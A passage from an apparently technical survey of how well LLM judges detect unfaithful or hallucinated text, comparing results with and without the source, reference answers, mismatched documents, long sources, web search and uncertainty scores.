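A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, did this with FEVER, a collection of claims paired with Wikipedia text. The model labelled each claim as supported or refuted and cited the sentences it had relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that depended on the evidence should now answer that there is not enough information. If a₀ is the accuracy before the deletion and a₁ the accuracy after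 it, both measured against the original labels, then

sensitivity = 1 − a₁/a₀

and a model that depends fully on its evidence scores 100%. GPT-4o mini scored 55%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 75% and Llama-3.1-8B 44%.

Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been legitimate, because the remaining text could still contain evidence that the model had not cited. Deng and colleagues therefore ran the deletion four times in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite then kept less than 2% of its original accuracy, but GPT-4o mini kept 22% and Llama-3.1-8B kept 32%, probably because they were answering partly from memory. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B only on claims with complete evidence made this worse, and its sensitivity fell to 11%. Sensitivity rose to 99% when the training also included claims without their evidence, labelled "not enough information".

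### The same judges with and without the source

To measure what the source contributes, Kumar and colleagues had each judge label the same items with and without it. The two prompts differed only in the block that contained the source. Both listed the kinds of error to look for, so the judge was told what counted as a mistake even when it couldn't see the source. The main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled each item three times. The researchers repeated key tests with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

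The cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 100 from each of its eleven datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The judges state only whether each claim is supported, so their verdicts can be compared directly with the human labels. Without the document, the three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, not far above chance (0.5). With the document, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Gemini scored higher with the document on all eleven datasets.

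The weakest judge that saw the source did much better than the best judge that didn't. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini at list prices, but without the source, balanced accuracy varied by only 0.022 across the three judges. Kumar and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish a ceiling. A model with broader knowledge could catch more false statements about public facts, but it still couldn't check claims about what a private document contains.

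The RAGTruth test was harder because the judge had to quote the incorrect words. It used 250 answers with 384 marked errors, plus 50 answers without errors. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated from the overlap in characters between the judge's quotations and the annotators' marks.

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source | Recall without the source |
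|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 | 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 | 75% |

Judges that could not see the source had a precision of only about 11% to 13%, calculated from their recall and F1 scores. They found much of the faulty text, but only by flagging a large share of all the text. In answers with no errors, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text. Judges that could see the source also flagged far too much, marking 25% to 57% of the text in those answers.

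Adding the user's question to the blind prompt changed F1 by only −0.015 to +0.019. This matters because many general-purpose judging prompts include the question and the answer but have no place for retrieved passages.

Kumar and colleagues also tried to improve the blind judge by adding a check for contradictions within the answer. On a larger RAGTruth sample, false positives fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but recall fell from 65% to 30%. Most of the errors contradicted the source passages without contradicting anything else in the answer.

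### The cost in precision

The effect on precision is clearest in the FRANK summaries. Gemini judged 632 sentences from 310 news summaries, 320 with an error and 312 without.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the article | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 54.4% |
| With the article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 73.9% |

The blind judge had slightly higher recall than the judge that saw the article, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms. Its precision was less than four points above the 50.6% (320/632) that flagging every sentence would have given.

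In this sample about half the sentences were wrong. To see what the same judge would do on better summaries, take 1,000 sentences of which 100 contain an error, and keep its recall and false-positive rate fixed. The precision formula, pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), then gives:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the article | 93 | 720 | 11% |
| With the article | 84 | 279 | 23% |

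The blind judge would flag 813 of the 1,000 sentences, and about one in nine of those would contain an error, compared with one in ten sentences picked at random. The informed judge would flag 363, and about one in four or five of those would contain an error. The text is 90% faithful, but the estimated rate would be about 64% using the informed judge and 19% using the blind judge.

Rewriting the formula as odds separates the effect of the judge from the effect of the error rate:

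precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × r / f

The first factor on the right depends only on how common errors are, and the second, r/f, depends only on the judge. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is unfaithful by r/f, so at a ratio of 1 it carries no information. The next table gives the ratio for Gemini on three collections, along with the precision if 10% of items were unfaithful. For LLM-AggreFact and the blind judge on HaluEval, recall is calculated from the published balanced accuracy and false-positive rate.

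| Collection | Source shown? | Recall r | False-positive rate f | r/f | Precision at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | no | 93% | 80% | 1.2 | 11% |
| FRANK | yes | 84% | 31% | 2.7 | 23% |
| LLM-AggreFact | no | 58% | 43% | 1.3 | 13% |
| LLM-AggreFact | yes | 74% | 15% | 4.9 | 35% |
| HaluEval question answering | no | 83% | 54% | 1.5 | 15% |
| HaluEval question answering | yes | 85% | 15% | 5.7 | 39% |

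Removing the source changed the false-positive rate more than it changed recall on all three collections. On HaluEval, the judge without the source caught almost as many wrong answers as the judge with it, but it also flagged more than half of the correct ones.

A likely reason is that the judge has been told to look for unsupported claims but cannot confirm that any claim is supported. A summary sentence that gives a name, a date and a sum of money looks the same whether the article contains those details or the model invented them. An informed judge can check them against the article, while a blind judge has to decide how readily to flag details in general. A prompt that lists possible errors may push it towards flagging them.

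Showing the question to a judge that cannot see the source can make it flag more correct answers. On HaluEval, such a judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw the answer alone. Removing the question raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790. Kumar and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that the question prompted the judge to form its own answer and flag any that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation remains a guess.

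### Checking the evidence

The claim that a judge finds more errors when it has the source is less secure than the claim about false positives. On 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 marked errors, Gemini appeared to find 366 errors without the passages and 514 with them, a gain in recall of 26.3 percentage points. But the gain depends on how the researchers matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors. Those counts come from a generous method, in which a small language model decided whether a complaint identified the error. Under a strict method, which required the complaint to quote text that overlapped with the error, the gain disappeared, with recall at 95% without the passages and 92% with them.

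The strict method can give a blind judge too much credit, because a judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap with nearly every error in it, even if its complaints are about something else. The generous method relies on another model's opinion, which no person checked. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated a sample of the matching, it largely agreed on RAGTruth but credited the judge with about 20 percentage points fewer of the errors on FRANK, both with and without the article. The FRANK recall figures may therefore be too high. The overall improvement on FRANK does not depend on the generous method, because an earlier run with strict matching gave balanced accuracies of 0.59 without the article and 0.79 with it.

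The FRANK figures also depend on how the researchers combined the three runs. They counted a sentence as flagged if any run flagged it, which raises both recall and the false-positive rate. If the runs were independent, a single-run false-positive rate of f₁ would become 1 − (1 − f₁)³ over three runs, so the blind judge's combined rate of 80% would imply a single-run rate of about 42%. Runs of the same model tend to agree, so the true single-run rate probably lies between 42% and 80%. When the judge sees the article, the same calculation gives a single-run rate between 12% and 31%. A developer who calls the judge once should therefore expect fewer false alarms than the FRANK table suggests, but also fewer errors caught. On LLM-AggreFact, the researchers took the majority verdict of the three runs, and the blind judge still flagged 43% of the supported claims.

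Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, who work at the company Hosho, wrote down numerical predictions before most of their experiments. They tested 81, of which 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. Many of the failed predictions were about how much the source would help on individual items. The predictions for LLM-AggreFact held, with every blind judge scoring at most 0.65 and every informed judge at least 0.75. The main prediction for FRANK also held, but this adds little evidence because the researchers had already seen results with and without the article when they wrote it. They separately predicted that the article would cut false positives by at least 20 points on error-free summaries from XSum, but the reduction was 12.5 points. The predictions are in a private repository without an independent timestamp, so outsiders cannot verify when they were made.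 The datasets are public, so others can repeat the experiments.

Seeing the source didn't always help the judge. On translations from English, showing it the English sentence lowered recall by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian. Many translation errors, such as bad grammar, are visible in the translation itself, and the researchers suspect that the English text distracted the judge from them. They also sorted 49 types of error from four collections by where the evidence for the error lies. Showing the judge the source or instructions changed recall by an average of −0.10 when the evidence was entirely in the output and +0.21 when it was entirely outside. The location of the evidence correlated with the gain in recall at 0.646, or 0.578 without the two translation pairs. Parts of this analysis rely on the generous matching method.

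### Other comparisons with and without the source

In 2023, Li and colleagues found that giving ChatGPT facts retrieved from Wikipedia raised its accuracy as a judge on HaluEval's question-answering items from 62.59% to 76.83%. Its accuracy rose from 86.22% to 90.73% on general user queries, but only from 72.40% to 73.80% on dialogue. They did not run this comparison on summaries because ChatGPT already had the article being summarized, though its accuracy there was only 58.53%.

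Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern three years later. Seeing the supporting text raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852 on question answering, but only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries. The last two gains could be due to chance. Access to a source evidently does not guarantee that the judge can use it, particularly when the source is long.

However, the two models made different kinds of errors without the supporting text. ChatGPT's accuracy on question answering corresponds to about 3,740 wrong verdicts on 10,000 items. In 3,109 of these it accepted a false answer, while Gemini tended to reject correct ones. The prompts and the selection of items also differed, so the models alone may not account for the contrast. Still, the results show that a judge that can't check a claim against the source may lean towards either accepting plausible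 text or flagging unverified details.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) give more examples of leniency in *MedHallu*, a collection of 10,000 medical questions and answers based on research abstracts. They tested judges with and without the text needed to answer each question. They report precision and F1, from which recall can be calculated as R = P × F1 / (2P − F1).

| Judge | Precision without the text | Precision with it | Recall without the text | Recall with it |
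|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 88% | 75% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 82% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 78% | 39% | 82% |

Seeing the source helped the two smaller models almost entirely by raising their recall. Across general-purpose models other than GPT-4o, average F1 rose from 0.533 without the source to 0.784 with it. Models fine-tuned on medical text gained less, from 0.522 to 0.660. Their specialist training did not make up for the missing source, since without it they scored slightly below the general-purpose models.

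Pandit and colleagues built the collection in a way that exaggerates the misses. They looked for false answers that at least one of three models, without the supporting text, preferred to the correct answer. GPT-4o mini was one of those models, so the test contains many answers chosen because they had fooled it or similar judges. The definition of an error is also broader than unfaithfulness. About 76% of the false answers are classed as misunderstanding the question, and the example given for this category is a true statement about vitamin C that doesn't address what was asked. MedHallu confirms that supporting text helps, but it is weak evidence of how the errors of a judge without the source would divide between misses and false alarms on ordinary summaries.

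Pandit and colleagues also let the judges answer "not sure", which a judge should ideally do whenever it lacks the evidence. With this option but without the supporting text, GPT-4o gave a definite verdict on only 34% of items, and its precision rose from 72% to 80%. GPT-4o mini gave a definite verdict on 98% of items even though it lacked the same text, and its precision fell from 77% to 67%.

Trained detectors also lose accuracy without the source, but the size of the loss varies widely by task. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a small classifier on HaluEval with the supporting text, then removed that text from the test items. The classifier is not a prompted judge, but the comparison helps show how well the test items can be classified without the source.

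| HaluEval task | F1 with the text | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Without the source, the classifier lost most of its advantage on summaries over flagging every item, which gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the items are unfaithful. On question answering, removing the supporting text barely affected the classifier, although it affected Gemini more than on any other task. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the false answers contain implausible names and numbers that the classifier could spot from the question and answer alone. Length may be another clue, since the instructions for writing false answers allowed them to be about five words longer than the correct one. A classifier trained on thousands of such items can learn these patterns, but they would not help it detect errors that a model makes unprompted.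 High accuracy without the source can therefore mean that a benchmark's errors are easy to recognise by style.

### When another system acts on the flags

False alarms do more than waste readers' time if a system automatically revises whatever the judge flags. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 300 HaluEval questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question, a judge reported any errors, and Llama revised its answer in response. The blind judge saw the question and the answer but not the supporting text. They then scored the revised answers against the known ones.

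| Feedback to the answering model | Correct answers after one revision |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 77% |
| Report from blind Gemini | 73% |
| Instruction to revise, with no report | 74% |
| Report from informed Gemini | 78% |

The blind judge's reports made the answers slightly worse, but the difference from a bare instruction to revise was within the range of chance. The informed judge's gain was also within that range. The difference between blind and informed reports was much larger with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Its reports lowered the share of correct answers by 7.3 percentage points when it could not see the supporting text and raised it by 15.7 points when it could. In two further runs, the losses were 6.3 and 6.7 points and the gains were 15.0 and 15.7 points.

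## What to show when the source is long, missing or replaced by a reference answer

Developers often cannot show the judge the exact source. The retrieval system may not have saved its passages, the document may be a whole book, or the only text on file may be a reference answer written for an earlier test. Some substitutes work almost as well as the source, but others work worse than showing the judge nothing. Kumar and colleagues compared several substitutes, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

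### A reference answer in place of the source

FRANK includes a human-written reference summary of each article. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge this reference, first in place of the article and then alongside it. The last column of the table gives the precision, calculated with the precision formula, for a collection in which 10% of sentences contain an error. The recall for the reference alone was calculated from the published balanced accuracy and false-positive rate.

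| Shown with the summary | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Precision at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 54.4% | 11% |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 53.5% | 11% |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 57.9% | 13% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 73.9% | 23% |

With only the reference, the judge did no better than with the summary alone. The article raised the judge's precision by 19.5 points, but adding the reference to the article reduced that gain by 16.0 points, or 82%. Two repeat runs gave almost the same results.

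A simple model explains why the reference is a poor substitute. Let c be the share of faithful sentences that the reference also supports. A judge that flags every sentence without support in the reference has a false-positive rate of

f = 1 − c

An article can have many good summaries that include different details, so c is low for summaries. The observatory reference, for example, left out Jupiter.

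This does not explain why the judge kept flagging such sentences when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in a long one, and that the judge therefore relied mainly on the reference. They did not test this directly, but the false-positive rate with both texts was much closer to the rate with the reference alone than with the article alone.

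On questions with a single correct answer, the reference answer helped. Kumar and colleagues used 500 HaluEval questions, each with a correct answer and a false one. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also saw the supporting text, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the supporting text. With both, it was about 0.90. Here c is close to 1, because a correct answer repeats the reference. The false-positive rate was 4.4% with the reference and 15% with the supporting text. If 10% of answers were wrong, precision would be about 69% with the reference and 39% with the supporting text.

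Part of that advantage comes from the test's design, since matching two nearly identical answers is easy. Recall is a fairer comparison, and the reference was only slightly ahead on it, at 88% to 85%. Kumar and colleagues added this experiment after their planned ones, but two repeat runs gave the same result.

The advantage also depends on the answers being as short as the reference. Most of the questions Valjakka and colleagues used also had one correct answer, but full-sentence replies that added true details led to many false positives. So a reference works best when the judge only has to decide whether the answer to the question matches it.

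An answer can also match the reference without being faithful to the source. A model can give the right answer from memory when the retrieved passages don't contain it, and a judge that sees only the reference will pass that answer.

### The wrong document

Kumar and colleagues also gave the judge a source of about the same length from a different item in the same task. They used RAGTruth question answering, with 250 answers that had errors and 50 that did not. The table gives the judge's average number of complaints per error-free answer, pooled over three runs.

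| Shown with the answer | Recall | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92% | 7.5 |

False positives rose by about 69% with the wrong document, though the exact increase is uncertain because the figure of 12.4 comes from a larger set of 100 error-free answers. Recall also rose by 15 points, even though the wrong document held no information about the errors. The judge probably flagged more of the text, and some of the extra flags happened to match real errors. Recall alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the document had helped.

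Irrelevant text also misled models that were answering questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 32% and 45% of the HaluEval questions correctly with no supporting text, but each answered 20% correctly when given the text for a different question.

A judge can receive the wrong document by accident. A developer might rerun a search after the collection has changed, or a logging error might pair an answer with another user's passages. A sudden jump in flags could then come from mismatched passages rather than from the model that wrote the answers. Saving the retrieved passages with each answer prevents the problem. If the passages are lost and nobody can tell which ones the system used, the evidence suggests it is better to show the judge no passages than to guess.

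### Too much text, or too little

Extra documents do much less harm when the true source is among them. When Kumar and colleagues mixed the source with 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents, the judge's recall fell from 92.3% to 90.3%, 88.7% and 87.3% respectively. With ten extra documents, the judge kept about 85% of the recall it had gained from seeing the source. So a developer who knows the source is in a small set of documents can show the judge the whole set with only a small loss of recall.

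The test provides less evidence about very long inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAGTruth's question-answering sources average only about 1,300 characters. Even with ten more documents of that size, the input is only a few pages long.

The opposite approach is to cut the source down. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues picked the three source sentences closest to each claim in the answer, which came to 11% of the source. They compared this extract with the whole source, the source without the extract, and a version with numbered sentences, where the judge had to cite a sentence for each error it reported. In all four cases, the judge also saw the question and a list of error types.

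| Shown with the answer | Recall | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Closest 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| The other 89% | 87.0% | nearly 10 |
| Whole source, numbered, with citations | 92.2% | 2.88 |

The extract kept 98% of the recall (90.8 versus 92.7) but added some false positives. Removing those sentences lowered recall by less than 6 points but almost tripled the false positives. This is probably because the judge, like a blind judge, cannot confirm a faithful claim without the supporting sentence but can still flag an unsupported one.

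If the search that selects an extract misses the supporting sentence, the judge is likely to flag a faithful claim as unfaithful. Developers can limit this by selecting more passages, since the distractor test suggests that a few irrelevant ones reduce accuracy only slightly.

Of the ways to reduce false positives in the study, requiring citations lowered recall the least, by half a point. The effect was modest, and it comes from a single run. On the 33 of 166 answers that were free of errors, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer, or from 111 to about 95 in total. Kumar and colleagues had predicted a cut of at least 25%, but the actual cut was 14%. A prompt that requires citations should also let the judge report that no sentence mentions a claim, because an invented detail has no sentence to cite.

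Rewriting the source for the judge did not help. When Kumar and colleagues asked the judge to restate the source before giving its verdict on HaluEval summaries, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. It fell further, to about 0.645, when the judge restated its instructions instead, so the loss may come from the extra step rather than from mistakes in the restatement. On question answering, restating the source made almost no difference. Giving the judge a written map of which source sentences supported or contradicted each claim produced 5.5 times as many false positives as giving it the plain source.

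### When the source is there but barely helps

On HaluEval dialogue and summarisation, even the complete source raised balanced accuracy by only 0.025 and 0.011. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not use texts this long. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation for summaries, because FRANK also consists of news articles, and there the article raised balanced accuracy by about 0.2. Length should also matter less when the judge sees only the five most relevant passages, yet this changed balanced accuracy from 0.692 to 0.680, a difference that could be due to chance.

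Part of the reason may be that HaluEval's errors were deliberately created to be plausible, whereas systems made FRANK's by accident. A judge given the right passage can still fail to detect that a plausible sentence goes beyond it.

### Long documents

Chen and colleagues measure the effect of length more directly. Their collection, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied text. The median text is 2,800 characters long, and the longest is 94,000. People labelled each sentence of the answers, and about 35% of the answers contain at least one unfaithful sentence. The table gives F1 by source length for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a prompted judge, and for a version of Mistral-7B that the researchers trained to detect errors.

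| Length of source | Prompted judge | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 0.712 | 0.725 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| Over 5,000 | 0.621 | 0.504 |

Both judges did worse on the longest sources, but the prompted judge's performance fell less. The 5,000-character boundary is under a thousand words, far less than either model can accept as input, so a judge may check a document poorly even if it fits in the prompt.

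Some of the drop could have other causes. F1 depends on the share of unfaithful answers, which may vary with length, and the longer texts may cover harder subjects. The human labels are also less reliable when the source is long. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the long texts, and they collected up to six labels per sentence to compensate. Any remaining errors would make the judge seem less accurate than it is.

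Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, studied an extreme case, summaries of whole novels. They hired people who had already read a novel published in 2023 or 2024, recent enough that the models were unlikely to know it. These readers checked 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books, at a cost of about $5,200. The researchers then had models check 723 of the claims, from seven of the shorter books, using four kinds of evidence:

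- no text from the book
- the quotations that the human readers had given as evidence
- the five passages that a keyword search ranked closest to the claim
- the entire book

The judges did very poorly without any text. The best result came from Claude 3 Opus with the entire book, but its F1 on unfaithful claims was only 58.2%. Flagging every claim would have given an F1 of about 17%, since 69 of the 723 claims were unfaithful. If the judge's precision and recall were equal, about two in five of its flags were wrong. The models date from early 2024, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

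The reasons for the errors are more likely to last. The readers' quotations were always relevant, yet judges did worse with them than with either the search results or the full book. Short quotations often made sense only to someone who knew the surrounding story. Refuting about half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning. For example, one summary claimed that a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business, but in the book the father pays bribes to get him the job he wants. Another summary described a largely linear story as non-linear, which no single passage can confirm or refute.

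This limits the lesson from RAGTruth, where a few sentences gave the judge almost everything it needed. They were enough because most claims in a short answer restate one fact from one place. To check a claim about a character's motives or a report's overall conclusion, the judge needs far more of the text. But the average summary in FABLES has 24 claims and the average book has about 121,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so checking each claim against the full book takes about 2.9 million tokens per summary. Checking only the broad claims against the full document, and the rest against retrieved passages, would use fewer tokens.

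### When the text contradicts what the judge knows

Even a short, complete source can be hard to apply if it contradicts what the judge learned in training. The source may report a recent change, describe a fictional world or be wrong, but the judge is still supposed to go by it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reference answers in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took questions from four collections and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. Each question also had two full-sentence answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. The judge had to grade both answers by the reference it was given.

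The table shows judges' accuracy before and after the researchers replaced the reference answer with one of the same general type from another question (a person for a person, for instance). A judge that grades at random is right 50% of the time. A judge that knows the true answer and ignores the reference scores 0% after the swap, because it rejects the answer that matches the new reference and accepts the one that doesn't. SciQ consists of science questions, and FreshQA of questions whose answers may change over time.

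| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, swapped | FreshQA, original | FreshQA, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 96.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 97.1% | 64.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 98.1% | 69.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 97.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 95.1% |

The most common mistake was a false positive, in which the judge rejected an answer that matched the new reference. Further tests suggested that the judge's own knowledge was the cause. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given. When the replacement was a person, the drop was larger for famous people than for obscure ones.

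Larger models were not consistently better. Lee and colleagues also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples and writing more detailed instructions, but none of these solved the problem. The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. Evidently, the step-by-step prompt did not help ordinary models as much as training to reason does.

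Many of the swapped references were absurd. One replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with an unrelated person. A judge might reasonably treat such a reference as a mistake in the data. Unexpected facts in real sources are usually more believable, such as the appointment of a new chief executive. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's drop shrank from 48.7 to 22.0 points on SciQ and from 32.8 to 8.4 on FreshQA. The problem is smaller in realistic cases but still large enough to matter for older judges.

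A judge's own knowledge can also make it too lenient when a summary adds something true that the source does not contain. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests this by inserting short descriptions into correct summaries. For a story that mentions Belfast, the added description might be "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true, or "a city in America", which is false. The judge had to sort 1,336 summaries into those with no addition, a true addition or a false one. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing.

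Qi and colleagues then read 30 mistakes that GPT-4o made while reasoning step by step. In 19, it had judged an unfaithful summary to be free of hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added information came from the article. The sample contains only errors, so it does not show how often this happens overall.

With retrieval, the judge corrected 9 of the 19 mistakes when it received, for each claim, the most relevant passage from the article and a relevant fact from a knowledge base. It corrected 11 when it first checked the claim against the article and only then looked up outside facts. A difference of two cases is too small to show that the second design is better, but the design makes sense. A judge that has to decide whether the article supports a claim before considering whether the claim is true has less opportunity to confuse the two questions.

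Developers can test their own judge for both problems. They can change a well-known fact in both a source and a faithful summary of it, then check whether the judge wrongly flags the summary. They can also add a true fact that isn't in the source to a faithful summary, then check whether the judge misses the addition.

### Checking claims by searching for evidence

Sometimes nobody has the source, or there never was one because the model answered from memory. If the answer cites published works, a judge can look them up. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built such a judge for conversations about law, research and medicine, in which models had to cite a source for every factual claim. The judge works in four steps:

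1. A model extracts each claim together with the work it cites.
2. It searches the web in up to five rounds and stops once it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads the full text of promising pages and PDFs and keeps the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists and whether the work supports the claim.

The last decision catches errors that checking only the citation would miss. In one example, a model correctly cited a paper on the SimpleQA benchmark but described the benchmark's questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

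To test the judge, two people labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses about research. SAFE, an older method, reads only the snippets in search results. A third system, an OpenAI model, searched the web by itself.

| Compared with human labels | Does the cited work exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE (snippets only) | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
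| Fan and colleagues' judge (full text) | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| One person compared with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

Reading the full text appears to help with the harder decision. A snippet may leave out the table or footnote that supports a claim, so a judge that sees only the snippet wrongly flags the claim. However, the results differ on only a handful of claims, all of which concern research questions. The full-text judge took about as long as the OpenAI model but cost about a third as much.

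Searching for evidence comes close to measuring faithfulness when the claims cite other works, because each cited work acts as the source for its claim. Without citations, a search can only show whether some web page supports the claim, which tests factual correctness. A search also doesn't help when the source is a private meeting or an internal report.

### Scores that use no evidence at all

The cheapest options use only models. A developer can ask a judge whether an answer is true, relying on the judge's own knowledge, or estimate how uncertain the answering model was. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) compared both approaches on question-answering benchmarks. They define a hallucination as "any content that is nonfactual", so their results concern factual correctness.

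They tested two kinds of uncertainty score. Consistency scores measure how much the model's answers agree when it is given the same question several times. Token-probability scores use the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. These scores need only one answer and add almost no computation, but many commercial services do not provide the probabilities. Both kinds consistently beat judges that relied on their own knowledge, although the best individual score varied by benchmark.

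Semantic entropy is a widely used consistency score. It sorts N answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If seven of ten answers name one city and three name another, SE is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. If all ten name the same city, SE is 0, even if it is the wrong city.

That last case is common. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty scores on seven datasets. Of the questions that a model got wrong, between 39% (on ambiguous trivia questions) and 99% (on financial summaries) had all their sampled answers in one group, which makes semantic entropy zero. The 99% may be partly due to the grouping method, which compares overall similarity and so can put two summaries that differ in a single figure in the same group.

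Pawar and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For answers by GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The best of thirteen methods on each collection scored between 0.67 and 0.81, but no method was best on every collection, and the rankings are uncertain because each collection had at most 200 questions. Token probabilities helped detect some of the errors that the model repeated every time, but not those where it was also confident.

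A more basic limitation is that these scores can miss unfaithful sentences. A model that adds "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System" to its summary of the observatory notice will probably be confident about it and say the same thing each time, so the sentence will get a low uncertainty score. The scores also require access to the model that wrote the text, or at least to one that can answer the same prompt.

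Chen and colleagues compared SelfCheckGPT, a consistency method, with a judge that could see the source. The figures are for RAGTruth question answering, with SelfCheckGPT running on GPT-4-mini and the judge on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 21% | 94% | about 77% |
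| Judge with the source | 48% | 86% | about 20% |

About 18% of these answers were unfaithful, so flagging all of them would have given a precision of 18%. SelfCheckGPT's precision was barely higher, partly because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1. That choice can favour flagging almost everything when a method separates faithful from unfaithful answers badly. Using Claude for SelfCheckGPT as well made little difference. On HaluEval's short answers, SelfCheckGPT had a slightly higher F1 than the judge (0.87 against 0.83), and on TRIVIA+ it came close. Consistency scores can therefore be useful when answers are short and there is nothing to check them against, but they are a poor replacement for a source when one is available.

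### Choosing what to show

| What is available | What to show the judge | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A short source | All of it, with numbered sentences and required citations | Some false positives |
| A source and a reference summary | The source only | Many more false positives if the reference is included |
| A reference for a question with one short answer | The reference, plus the passages if faithfulness matters | False positives when answers add details |
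| The source among a few other documents | All the documents | Slightly more misses |
| A long source, with claims about single facts | A generous selection of passages close to each claim | False positives when the selection omits the support |
| A long source, with claims about the whole | The full document | More errors than with a short source |
| A document that may be the wrong one | Nothing until someone confirms it | Very many false positives if it is wrong |
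| No source, but citations to published works | The full text of the cited works | False positives when the search misses the relevant passage |
| No source and no citations | Evidence from a search, or use an uncertainty score; report the result as factual correctness | True additions pass; uncertainty scores also miss errors that the model repeats confidently |

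## Choosing the judge model

Accuracy depends on the judge model even when the prompt includes the source. Liu and colleagues gave six judge models the same 2,675 RAGTruth responses, with the same sources and criterion, and the models' balanced accuracy ranged from 64% to 83%.

Five of the six judges are decision models. A decision model receives a question and a fixed list of answers, each with a description, and returns only its choice and a probability for each answer. This makes it fast and cheap, but unlike an ordinary language model, it can't explain its verdict by quoting the faulty words or citing the sentence that contradicts them. The sixth judge, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, is a general-purpose model. The researchers asked it for a verdict and a probability, without an explanation.

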